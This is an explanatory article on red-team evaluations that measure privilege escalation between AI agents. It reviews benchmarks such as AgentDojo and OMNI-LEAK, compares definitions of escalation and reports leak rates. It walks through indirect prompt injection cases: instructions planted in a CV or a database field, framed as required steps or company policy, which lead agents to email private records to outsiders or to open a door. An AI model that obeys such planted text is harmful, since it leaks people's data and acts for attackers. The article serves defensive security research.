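# Designing red-team evaluations that measure privilege escalation between AI agents

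## Agents, permissions and what single-agent tests measure

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by querying a database, sending an email or running code. It chooses each action based on the text in its context. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory or delegated tasks. Such systems are already in commercial use. *ACIARENA* (An, Li et al., 2026) gives the examples of Cursor, a programming tool in which planner, worker and reviewer agents divide up a job, and Salesforce's Agentforce, which coordinates specialised agents for businesses.

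Agents in the same system can be given different permissions for security. For example, an agent that reads documents from strangers does not need access to the payroll. Red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a system on purpose and record what happens, can test whether this separation holds. Most red-team evaluations have tested one agent at a time. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 red-teaming studies that had released code, data or attacks, along with 11 benchmarks, and found mainly single-agent settings.

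### An office with four agents

Suppose a company runs four agents for its staff. A reader agent opens public documents, such as web pages and job applicants' CVs. A records agent answers questions using a database of private staff records. A mail agent sends email. The fourth, an orchestrator, takes a request from a staff member, splits it into parts, hands the parts to the other agents and combines their answers.

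| Agent | May read | May do | Takes tasks from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Public documents, including those from strangers | Return a summary | Orchestrator |
| Records agent | Private staff records, if the logged-in user has the right to see them | Return query results | Orchestrator |
| Mail agent | The task it receives | Send email to any address | Orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the other agents' replies | Delegate tasks | The user |

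The middle columns list each agent's privileges, meaning what it may read, change or trigger. People also have different privileges. A personnel manager may see the staff records and a receptionist may not, and ordinary software in front of the database enforces this regardless of how the records agent interprets the request. Delegation means handing a task to another agent, which carries it out with its own privileges. The orchestrator cannot open the database or send an email itself, but it can delegate both tasks. The four agents also share a memory, a file of notes on work in progress that each can read and add to. The records agent keeps private data out of this file, but the mail agent can still encounter a sentence that the reader agent copied there from a CV days earlier.

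The office closely resembles a system that researchers have built and attacked. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) connected an orchestrator to a database agent that queries a public and a private table, and to another agent that sends email notifications. When the user lacks the necessary privilege, the database agent cannot retrieve the private table or learn that it exists.

That safeguard protects against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse. A receptionist could jailbreak the records agent completely and still get nothing, because the agent has no access to give while a receptionist is logged in. Naik and colleagues make the same point about direct prompt injection, where the attacker types overriding instructions straight into the system.

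In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while doing a task for someone else. For example, a job applicant with no login can put instructions in a CV, and they take effect when the personnel manager asks an agent to summarise this week's applications. Language models are inherently vulnerable to this because they work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains.

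### What a red-team evaluation consists of

A red-team evaluation starts from a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control and know, and what they want. Small changes to the threat model can change the results considerably. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, but they had only one turn to do it. Real attackers would rarely know so much, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability.

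The testers then need a test system (the agent with its tools and data), a set of attacks, and a rule for scoring each run as a success or a failure. Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. This rate means little unless the testers define both an attempt and a success. Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks through a public competition, in which participants could try an attack as often as they liked and ask for judging only when they thought it had worked. Participants made 271,588 tries and 67,634 requests for judging, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The researchers count every try as an attempt, which gives an ASR of about 3%. Counting only requests for judging would give about 13%.

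The last measure is benign utility, which is how often the system completes legitimate tasks. Without it, an agent that does nothing would appear perfectly secure. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program and restricts how information flows through it. On tasks that required the agent to adjust its plan midway, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed none of the tasks.

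### Three benchmarks from 2024

Much of the single-agent evidence goes back to three benchmarks from 2024, which differ mostly in how much of an agent's work they run.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) runs the least of the agent's task. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. The requests all lead an agent to fetch outside content, but the test skips that step. It assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and received a reply containing the attacker's instruction, and checks what the agent does next. For the 30 instructions that aim at direct harm, such as a money transfer, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. The other 32 aim to steal data and need two steps. The agent must first call a tool that extracts the data. GPT-4 then makes up a plausible reply from that tool,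 and the agent must send the result to the attacker. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of cases overall, and in 47% when the researchers put a stock phrase demanding obedience before the instruction. These rates exclude runs in which the model produced unusable output.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), covers more kinds of attack. It tests ten agents, each working alone in a different scenario, such as e-commerce or investment. Besides indirect injection, the agents face direct injection, poisoned memory, backdoors hidden in their instructions, and mixtures of these. The attacker also has 400 tools that it can add to the agents' toolkits, and an attack succeeds when the agent uses the attacker's tools. Averaged over 13 models, indirect injection succeeded in 27.55% of cases, memory poisoning in 7.92% and mixed attacks in 84.30%.

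ASB also combines security and usefulness in a single score, which multiplies the share of tasks completed when there is no attack by one minus the ASR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task and had an ASR of 56.44%, so its score was 1.00 × (1 − 0.5644), or 43.56%. Mixtral-8x7B had a lower ASR of 19.01% but scored zero because it completed no tasks. Multiplying the two factors prevents a model that completes no tasks from scoring well because of a low ASR, but readers can't tell from a low score alone which factor caused it.

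*AgentDojo* comes closest to testing an agent in realistic work. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) whose contents change as the agent acts on them. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. The agent chooses its own tools and comes across the planted text while working on the task. Afterwards, a short program inspects the environment to check, for example, whether the money moved or the email went out. The researchers decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

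AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attacker's goal in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In 2024, every model tested solved less than 66% of the tasks without attacks, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, probably in part because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

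### What has followed them by 2026

*SecOPD* (2026) and *SecPO* (2026), two proposals for training models to resist injection, still report results on *AgentDojo*, using version 1.2.1, which has grown to 949 pairs. But Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to replan based on what it finds, and they note that outside content in the older benchmarks rarely contains instructions an agent ought to follow. A defence can therefore score well by ignoring every such instruction, even though real work requires following some of them, such as "please log in first". Their replacement has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, all of which require replanning and contain helpful third-party instructions. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in *AgentDojo* and one in both InjecAgent and ASB. Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injection, had an ASR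 of 1.9% on *AgentDojo* and 9.0% on the new tasks.

Other successors change the attacks or the scoring. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks on the tasks of both benchmarks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) adds an automated attacker that refines its attempts. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), DTap's judge inspects the final state of the software without calling a language model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports that WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web-browsing agents, separates partial progress by the attacker from a completed goal.

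The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, has no fixed list of attacks. In the competition, 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The organiser, the security company Gray Swan, has continued to hold rounds, through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

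All of these target a single agent, but benchmarks for multi-agent systems have begun to appear. An and colleagues assembled 1,356 cases across six existing multi-agent designs. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reported in October 2026 that James Peters-Gill and colleagues had used a benchmark named MultiAgentDojo to test a safeguard for agents that pass work to one another.

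### Why a single-agent score does not settle the multi-agent case

In the office example, the applicant who wants the staff records puts a blunt instruction in the CV to send them to an outside address, and the reader agent tries to follow it. A single-agent test would give the reader a full set of tools and record a successful attack when it tried to use the database and the mail. In the office, the reader has neither tool. It can pass the instruction on in its summary, but the orchestrator may discard it as irrelevant to a list of applicants, and nothing further happens. Here the reader's ASR overstates the danger.

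A single-agent test can also miss the danger entirely. Suppose a job applicant's CV contains a passage that looks like a routine administrative step and calls for staff details to be sent to an outside address. The reader agent summarises the passage accurately, which is its job. The orchestrator, working for the personnel manager, takes the step to be part of the manager's request and asks the records agent for the details. The records agent supplies them because the manager has the right to see them. The mail agent sends the email because the orchestrator, which normally instructs it, has clearly told it to. One can fault the orchestrator's judgement, but it never saw the CV itself. The applicant obtains the staff records even though no agent went beyond its permissions.

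Single-agent scores would probably not have warned of the leak. The reader agent took no harmful action, and the records agent served an authorised user. The mail agent carried out a properly delegated task, which an evaluator would count towards benign utility. A more reliable mail agent would have made the leak more likely.

A tester cannot calculate the rate of escalation between agents by multiplying the scores of separate agents. In InjecAgent's data-stealing cases, GPT-4 completed the first step, extracting the data, 32.7% of the time. When it did, it sent the data 97.7% of the time, for an overall rate of 31.9%. Both steps were performed by one model with the planted instruction in its context throughout. In the office example, a separate mail agent performs the second step, and it receives only the orchestrator's messages, not the CV or the database. Its rate could be higher or lower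 than 97.7%, and InjecAgent has no run that measures it.

Naik and colleagues showed experimentally that such chains work. They planted one injection in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the private data and persuaded the orchestrator to have it emailed out. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address, and four of the five models they tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack. A single-agent test might have caught the database agent misbehaving, but it could not have shown that the data would leave, because that agent cannot send anything. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, also describes how an attacker's content can pass through honest specialists to a privileged tool without any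 agent misbehaving.

Attacking a whole multi-agent system is not enough to show that a failure comes from the interaction between agents. In the same review, Yang and colleagues call some failures inherited, meaning that they persist largely unchanged when the interaction is removed. If the company had also given the reader agent access to the database and the mail account, the blunt instruction in the CV might have worked on that agent alone. Including three more agents in the test would then have made the attack look multi-agent without adding to the finding.

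## What counts as privilege escalation between agents

Privilege escalation long predates language-model agents. On a shared computer, someone escalates vertically by gaining the administrator's powers, and horizontally by getting into another ordinary user's files. Both usually depend on a software flaw. The job applicant in the office example needs no such flaw, because every agent there stays within its permissions. The closer precedents are the confused deputy and collusion between apps.

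### The confused deputy and colluding apps

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the customer did not.

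Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a given file. The orchestrator in the office has a similar problem. It acts for the personnel manager, but its context also contains text that originated with the applicant, and it cannot reliably separate that text from the manager's instructions. Downstream agents make the problem worse. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a confused deputy failure between agents depends on the receiving agent treating the upstream request as sanctioned, and developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

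In collusion, programs combine their permissions to carry out an attack that none of them could carry out alone. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Soundcomber, a pair of malicious phone apps. The user has allowed only one app to record audio and only the other to use the internet, and never approved the combination. Together, the apps can capture a credit card number that the user speaks during a call and send it to the attacker.

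Bugiel and colleagues express this with a critical set of permissions Z, such as {record audio, use the internet}. If P(A) and P(B) are the permissions of apps A and B, collusion is possible when the apps can communicate and

Z ⊄ P(A), Z ⊄ P(B), but Z ⊆ P(A) ∪ P(B).

Neither app has all of Z, but the two together do. The formula cannot determine which combinations are dangerous, so whoever writes the security policy has to list them.

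### Escalation as doing more than the task needs

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal definition of privilege escalation for agents. Based on the principle of least privilege, it counts any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request as an escalation.

In their model, a user's query q starts a round of execution that passes through states S_0, S_1 and so on until no agent has anything left to do. In each state, an agent a produces a set of actions T_a. An action is either a tool call or a message to another agent, and it includes the arguments of the call or the text of the message. T_q is the minimal set of actions required to resolve q. If A is the set of all agents, an escalation has occurred when

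∃ S_i, a ∈ A, τ_a ∈ T_a : τ_a ∉ T_q.

Privilege escalation occurs when, in some state S_i, an agent a takes an action τ_a that the request did not require. Suppose the personnel manager asks for a summary of this week's applicants. The set of required actions, T_q, contains the orchestrator's message to the reader agent, the opening of the CVs and the reader's reply. If the orchestrator then asks the records agent for staff details, that message is already an escalation, even though no private data has moved yet.

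Ji and colleagues derive five attack routes by asking how an attacker could exploit each kind of event in the model.

| Event in the model | Attack route |
|---|---|
| A user sends a query to an agent | A malicious user types in overriding instructions (direct prompt injection) |
| A tool returns a result to an agent | The attacker plants instructions in the result (indirect prompt injection) |
| A document database returns text to an agent | The attacker plants instructions in the database |
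| An agent sends a message to another agent | An untrusted agent gets a trusted one to act for it (confused deputy) |
| An agent calls a tool | An unverified third-party agent takes an unauthorised action itself |

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the message route on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. The user installs a third-party web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask the agent that controls the household's locks to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent complies. They also found that an attacker could get the same result with a benign search agent by planting the instruction in content that it retrieved.

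The main difficulty with the definition is determining T_q. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that they take it as given in their model, and acknowledge that it is often not known in advance. Sometimes even a careful reading of the request would not reveal it. In one of their tests, a homeowner asked an agent to give front-door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID. The agent, protected by CaMeL, called the expected tools in the expected order and gave access to the wrong person. The call lies outside T_q because its argument was wrong, but only someone who knows the daughter's real ID can tell.

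T_q may also not be unique. If the orchestrator could learn about the applicants from either the reader agent or the shared notes, there are two minimal ways to do the task, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use. Since a message's text is part of the action, even rewording the message could strictly count as a different action.

In their defence, SEAgent, Ji and colleagues label agents, tools and databases by properties such as trustworthiness and sensitivity, and block certain paths between them, rather than trying to compute T_q. For example, an unverified agent may not trigger any tool above low sensitivity, whether directly or through other agents. SEAgent stopped every attack in their tests, but its rules are based on trust, and what they allow can differ from what a task needs. It also blocked two legitimate tasks in which an agent consulted Wikipedia, labelled as unfiltered,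 and then tried to record health data or register an appointment.

### Escalation as gaining authority

The alternative is to start from the attacker's permissions. An attacker escalates privilege by using one or more agents to obtain an effect that the attacker's own permissions do not allow. An effect is anything that a permission governs, such as reading a record, sending an email from the company's account or opening a door. The escalation is between agents when the agent that the attacker reached lacked the privileges to produce the effect, so another agent had to supply some of the authority.

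Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), made a version of this idea precise for ordinary programs. They start from a list of memory locations that an attacker would like to overwrite. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each location, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The final content is the same whatever the attacker does.
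- The attacker could have written that content directly.

An attack therefore requires that the attacker control the effect and lack the authority to produce it alone. The formal definition covers only writing, so a test of agents has to cover reading too, but the same two checks apply. In the office example, a tester can remove the planted passage from the CV and see whether the staff details still go out. If they do not, the applicant controlled the leak. The tester can then confirm from the permissions table that the applicant had no right to the records. Because language models vary from run to run, the tester needs to compare leak rates with and without the passage over many runs.

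Some influence over protected things is legitimate. Submitting a longer program to the compiler should change the customer's bill. Rajani and colleagues allow for this by letting the programmer mark parts of a program as intentionally acting on someone else's behalf, and exempting those parts. Similarly, an applicant's CV is supposed to affect the summary that the manager reads, and perhaps who gets an interview. Testers need to list such permitted influence in advance so that they don't count every persuasive CV as an attack.

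The relevant permissions are the attacker's, which may differ from those of the user whose task is running. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent accesses a resource for the logged-in user who started the task, when the agent has permission to access it but the user does not. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. This definition leaves out the job applicant's attack, because the logged-in user there is the personnel manager, who is allowed to see the records. It would also leave out the leak that Naik and colleagues produced, which began with a privileged user's ordinary question. Siu and colleagues cover such cases separately, as indirect prompt injection. A tester who wants to know whether authority crossed between agents should count both kinds of attack.

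### Where the authority gets lost

Yang and colleagues use the term "transitive authorization failure" for cases where state, instructions or delegated authority pass from one agent to another and have effects outside their original purpose or scope. Somewhere along the chain of agents, a request's source, purpose or permitted scope has been lost. In the applicant's attack, all three are lost. The orchestrator mistakes the applicant's wishes for the manager's, a request for a summary leads to an email to a stranger, and a task limited to CVs extends to staff records.

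*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which losing the task's scope leads to an unauthorised payment. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that requires only read access. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

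According to *DelegateGuard* (2026), the root cause of escalation is a lack of attenuation: an agent that takes on a subtask receives more authority than it needs and holds it for too long. With attenuation, authority never grows at a handover, so Scope_{i+1} ⊆ Scope_i, where Scope_i is what the agent at step i may do.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested whether software can enforce such limits. They built a chain for reimbursing medical costs that ran from a client through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurance agent, with signed requests at every step. The software rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. It accepted a request in which permission to approve reimbursements had been added to the permissions the patient agent delegated to the hospital agent. The software checked only that the right agents appeared in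 the chain in the right order, not whether their permissions had grown. This test covered one component, and an outside attacker without the system's secret key could not have exploited the gap from end to end. In a separate experiment, a malicious hospital agent that held the key raised the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000, and its request passed the checks.

Under the authority-based definition, the extra permission that Donno and colleagues added is not yet an escalation, because an attacker gains nothing until an agent uses it on the attacker's behalf. It is therefore better to count the forbidden effect as the outcome and to use lost origin, purpose or scope to explain how the escalation happened.

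*When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "instruction privilege escalation", in a different sense, to mean a rise in the rank a model gives to an instruction. In this ranking, a user's instructions are above text returned by a tool. If an agent reads planted text and delegates it as a task, the receiving agent may treat it as a user's instruction. This may help an attacker, but no one has gained a permission.

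### Five hard cases

Both definitions are in use, sometimes side by side. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy and "prompt-injection privilege escalation" as separate threats. A confused deputy has legitimate authority but uses it in an unintended way. In prompt-injection privilege escalation, planted text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task does not require. The definitions often give the same result, but they differ in the following cases.

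| Case | Escalation by T_q? | Escalation by the attacker's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends a needless but harmless message | Yes | No |
| A malicious user asks for forbidden data | No | Yes |
| Two malicious agents pool their permissions | Yes | Only if a policy forbids the combination |
| A hijacked agent misuses its own tools | Yes | Yes, but not between agents |
| An attacker's text reaches every agent but no privileged tool | Yes | No |

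**A needless message.** After sending its summary, the reader agent also tells the mail agent that it has finished, and the mail agent does nothing. The task did not need this message, so it lies outside T_q. Counting it as an escalation would be a mistake, because systems whose agents send more messages would appear less secure. The authority-based definition avoids this mistake. It is also easier to apply, since the tester needs only the permissions table, while T_q requires a judgement on whether each message was necessary.

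Suppose a malicious user, such as a receptionist, asks for everyone's salary. T_q is whatever that request needs, so fetching the salaries is within T_q and there is no escalation under the formula. Yet Ji and colleagues include malicious users among their five attack routes. Their demonstration attached a guest's instruction to a homeowner's harmless request, so that the homeowner's intent could define T_q. That doesn't work when the malicious user makes the request alone. One could restrict T_q to requests the user is entitled to make, but this amounts to adopting the authority-based definition, with the company's own access rules as the ground truth.

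In the office, the software in front of the database would stop the receptionist. The attack becomes possible when agents have standing access of their own. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains why designers face a dilemma. Agents that inherit all of the user's authority have more than they need, but agents limited to their own accounts may be unable to finish the work. It concludes that the user's authorisation should be necessary, but not sufficient, for access further down the chain.

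**Pooled permissions.** An attacker supplies the company with two agents, one allowed to read staff records and the other allowed to send email. The first passes the records to the second, which emails them out. If the attacker's permissions include everything both agents may do, the attacker was already entitled to read and to send, so the attack wrongly counts as gaining nothing. T_q handles this case better because no user's request required the email. The authority-based definition needs a list of forbidden combinations, like Bugiel and colleagues' set Z, and whoever writes the security policy has to supply that list.

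Checking permissions one call at a time will not catch this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a single-agent version, "semantic privilege escalation", in which every tool call is authorised but their combined effect exceeds what anyone intended. Tracking authority along the whole chain helps but has limits. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders. A mail agent that may write to any address has many such destinations.

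In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted attacks made an agent misuse its own tools. Their test system, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for work such as managing cloud infrastructure, databases and email. They gave four models, including GPT-5, 100 legitimate requests each and combined every request with five attacks chosen at random from a set of 50, making 500 cases per model in each of two modes. Attacks succeeded in an average of 90.55% of cases in ReAct mode, where the agent decides on each step after seeing the result of the last, and 79.05% when the agent drew up a complete plan first.

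These attacks count as escalation under both definitions, since someone who can only plant text should not be able to delete a database. But the agent that receives the planted text also holds the tools, so no agent gains the use of another's authority. The 90.55% therefore does not measure how often an attack would succeed if that agent had to get another agent to act. The authority-based definition is more useful here because it depends on whose privileges produced the effect, which the tester can determine from the list of each agent's tools.

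GrantBox also shows one way to approximate T_q, by having a language model write each request along with a list of the tools the request should need. The list is easy to produce but much coarser than T_q, which also covers arguments and messages. Checking tool calls against it would not have caught the substituted ID in the front-door example.

**Influence without authority.** A sentence from the CV spreads to every agent's messages, but no agent uses a privileged tool because of it. Each changed message falls outside T_q and so counts as an escalation. The authority-based definition counts no escalation, which is the better answer. Yang and colleagues also treat the spread of an attacker's influence separately, as a containment failure. The spread may still matter, for instance if the sentence stays in the shared notes and affects a later task, so testers should record it separately. They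 also need to decide whether outsiders may alter the notes. If not, a planted note is already a forbidden effect.

### Who supplies the ground truth

The authority-based definition does better in four of the five cases, and also in the fifth once someone has listed the forbidden combinations. But it requires information that a deployed system may lack. Siu and colleagues describe what a perfect security check would need, including which inputs caused an action, where they came from and whether the action served the user's goal. In practice, defences have to estimate these with heuristics or another model.

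A tester is better placed than a defender to establish the attacker's authority and control. The tester assigns the permissions, plants the attack and can run the system again without it, so little guesswork is needed. Before the first run, the tester should also write down which combinations of permissions are forbidden, which outside influence is legitimate and whether shared memory is protected. These are policy decisions, and changing them afterwards could make a failed attack count as a success.

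## Why the test system needs enforced access control

A rule that receptionists may not read the staff records needs something to enforce it. In the office example, ordinary software in front of the database checks who is logged in. A test system could instead give the records agent full access and rely on an instruction to refuse receptionists. The permissions table would look the same, but a successful attack on this system would be much weaker evidence of escalation.

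### The argument for an enforced boundary

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker escalates privilege only by obtaining an effect that the attacker's own permissions do not allow.
2. To show that other agents supplied the missing authority, a tester has to rule out that the attacker could have got the same effect by a direct attack.
3. If only a model's instructions protect the data, a direct attack may work, because a jailbreak can get the model to ignore its instructions.
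4. A successful attack through several agents therefore demonstrates a gain in authority only if something other than a model blocks the direct route.

The first premise is the definition of escalation. The second, that direct attacks must fail completely, is needed because a measured direct success rate depends on how good the tester's jailbreaks are. Suppose a receptionist's jailbreaks get the records out of the instructed agent in 5% of attempts, while an attack through a CV succeeds in 20%. The other agents then appear to add 15 percentage points. But if a better jailbreak works 40% of the time, the receptionist gains nothing by going through the other agents. Software that won't open the table for a receptionist keeps the direct rate at zero however good the jailbreak is, unless the software has a bug.

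The third premise still applies to newer models, even though they resist many jailbreaks that worked on older ones. A model that withstands every jailbreak in the test might be vulnerable to one that the tester didn't try.

If every agent can already reach everything, an attack can show only that an agent was persuaded. For example, in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a file store and asked coding agents questions about its contents. Claude Opus 5 gave the forger's answer in 1 of 180 runs when it searched the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when it had to rely on a search by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A corrupted answer can do real damage, but no protected data moved and no agent used a privileged tool for the forger. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated protected property or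 boundary.

### What enforcement requires

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, while per-call authorisation determines whether the current user and session may make a particular call with particular arguments. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit) and found that all three provide capability gating by default and none provides per-call authorisation. A test built on default settings can therefore restrict each agent's tools without restricting the data those tools can reach. In the office, the records agent would have its database tool, but the system would not distinguish the manager's query from the receptionist's.

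The rules must also come from a source that no model can influence. If an agent looks up or writes its own permissions, an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the permissions too.

Testers should attack the boundary before they rely on it. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) spread the parts of protected records across several messages or agents. Software that checked each part separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, because no single part was recognisable as the record. Checking the parts together blocked all 480. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 authorised actions. The researchers built these cases to isolate the weakness, so the 86% failure rate doesn't indicate how common the weakness is in practice.

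They also pair each forbidden use with an authorised one and count a success only if the system blocks the first and completes the second. For the office, this means checking that the receptionist gets nothing from any direct attack and that the personnel manager can still read the records.

A test can also have too much enforcement. If the mail agent could send email only to company addresses, no injection could get it to email the records to an outsider, and the test would measure the address list instead of the agents. That is the right test for a company that has such a list. But to study escalation between agents, the tester needs to block the attacker's direct route and leave open a path through permissions the agents legitimately hold.

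### How OMNI-LEAK arranges this

*OMNI-LEAK*, which Naik and colleagues published in February 2026, uses this arrangement. The private table holds employees' Social Security numbers and is accessible only while a privileged user is logged in. The public table includes a free-text field for department names, where the researchers planted their attacks.

The attack takes effect when a privileged user asks a question such as which department a colleague works in, because the software then lets the database agent fetch the numbers. The leak also requires the other agents, because the database agent can't send email and the notification agent, which can, has no access to the database. Neither agent has any information about the other, so the numbers have to pass through the orchestrator.

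Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks. Three presented the leak as a step to complete before the user's question could be answered, three as company policy, and three as part of a required answer format. The tenth combined these approaches. Each attack had an explicit version, for an attacker who knows how the database is laid out, and an implicit version, for one who does not. The researchers ran every version with five ordinary questions on three sizes of database, with 5, 20 or 100 rows per table, and repeated each combination ten times:

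10 attacks × 2 versions × 5 questions × 3 databases × 10 repeats = 3,000 runs per model.

The tests covered five models from 2025. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were excluded beforehand because they could not handle simple questions even without an attack.

### Results and the expected-attempts metric

Instead of a success rate, Naik and colleagues report the expected number of user questions for one successful attack:

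E = ⌈total runs ÷ successful runs⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. Each combination of model, attack version and database size has 500 runs, so 30 leaks would give 500 ÷ 30 = 16.7, or E = 17. If no attack succeeds, E is infinite.

| Model | Explicit attacks: 5, 20, 100 rows | Implicit attacks: 5, 20, 100 rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
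| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞, ∞ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ∞, ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞, ∞ |

Elsewhere, the paper instead gives 13 for GPT-4.1-mini (implicit, 100 rows) and 33 for Gemini (explicit, 5 rows), but its breakdown by attack type fits the values in the table above.

Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the numbers at least once. The E of 500 for o4-mini reflects a single leak, its only one in 3,000 runs, which is too little evidence to rank it below Claude Sonnet 4. The other three models leaked often enough to show clearly that the attack works.

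Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse in a variant without the notification agent, where the attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table. With explicit attacks, it leaked about once every 9 to 12 questions. Naik and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have taught it to recognise phishing, and so to distrust a request to email data to a stranger. If so, its perfect score applies to one way of getting data out and may not hold for others.

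Claude Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on its position in the system. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the numbers leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrase of the planted instruction hid its purpose, so the orchestrator had no direct sign of the attack. With the roles reversed, no attack succeeded in four of the six conditions, and in the other two E was 84 and 250. Wang and Mannby's forged records also worked through a weaker model's summary, but here the attack leaked data that the attacker had no right to see.

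Knowing the database layout helped the attacker slightly against Gemini and more against GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, the values of E imply about 80 leaks in 1,500 runs when the attacker knew the layout (explicit attacks) and 36 when it didn't (implicit attacks). Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout adds little protection. It more than halved the leaks for GPT-4.1, but an attacker who can wait for more questions would still get the data.

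Database size had no consistent effect in tables of up to 100 rows. The researchers take this as a sign that large production databases may also be at risk. That may be true, but a list of 100 numbers fits easily into one email, and their data can't show what happens when the private table has a million rows.

E is useful because an attacker plants the text once, and each relevant question from a privileged user is then another attempt. Naik and colleagues point out that with one leak in 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. That estimate holds if each person asks one relevant question a day, since 100 × 5 = 500. But only privileged users can trigger the leak, so if 5 of the 100 are privileged, the same rate gives 500 ÷ 5 = 100 days. The questions must also lead the agent to the planted entry, and one of the five questions in the study asked about the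 employee whose row contained it.

Averaging over ten attacks, by contrast, seems to understate the danger from a competent attacker, who would prefer the best one. Against GPT-4.1, the implicit version of the combined attack had an E of 10, 17 and 10 on the three databases, compared with 42, 34 and 56 for all ten attacks together. The smaller values are rough because each comes from only 50 runs with three to five leaks.

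### Counting only verified leaks

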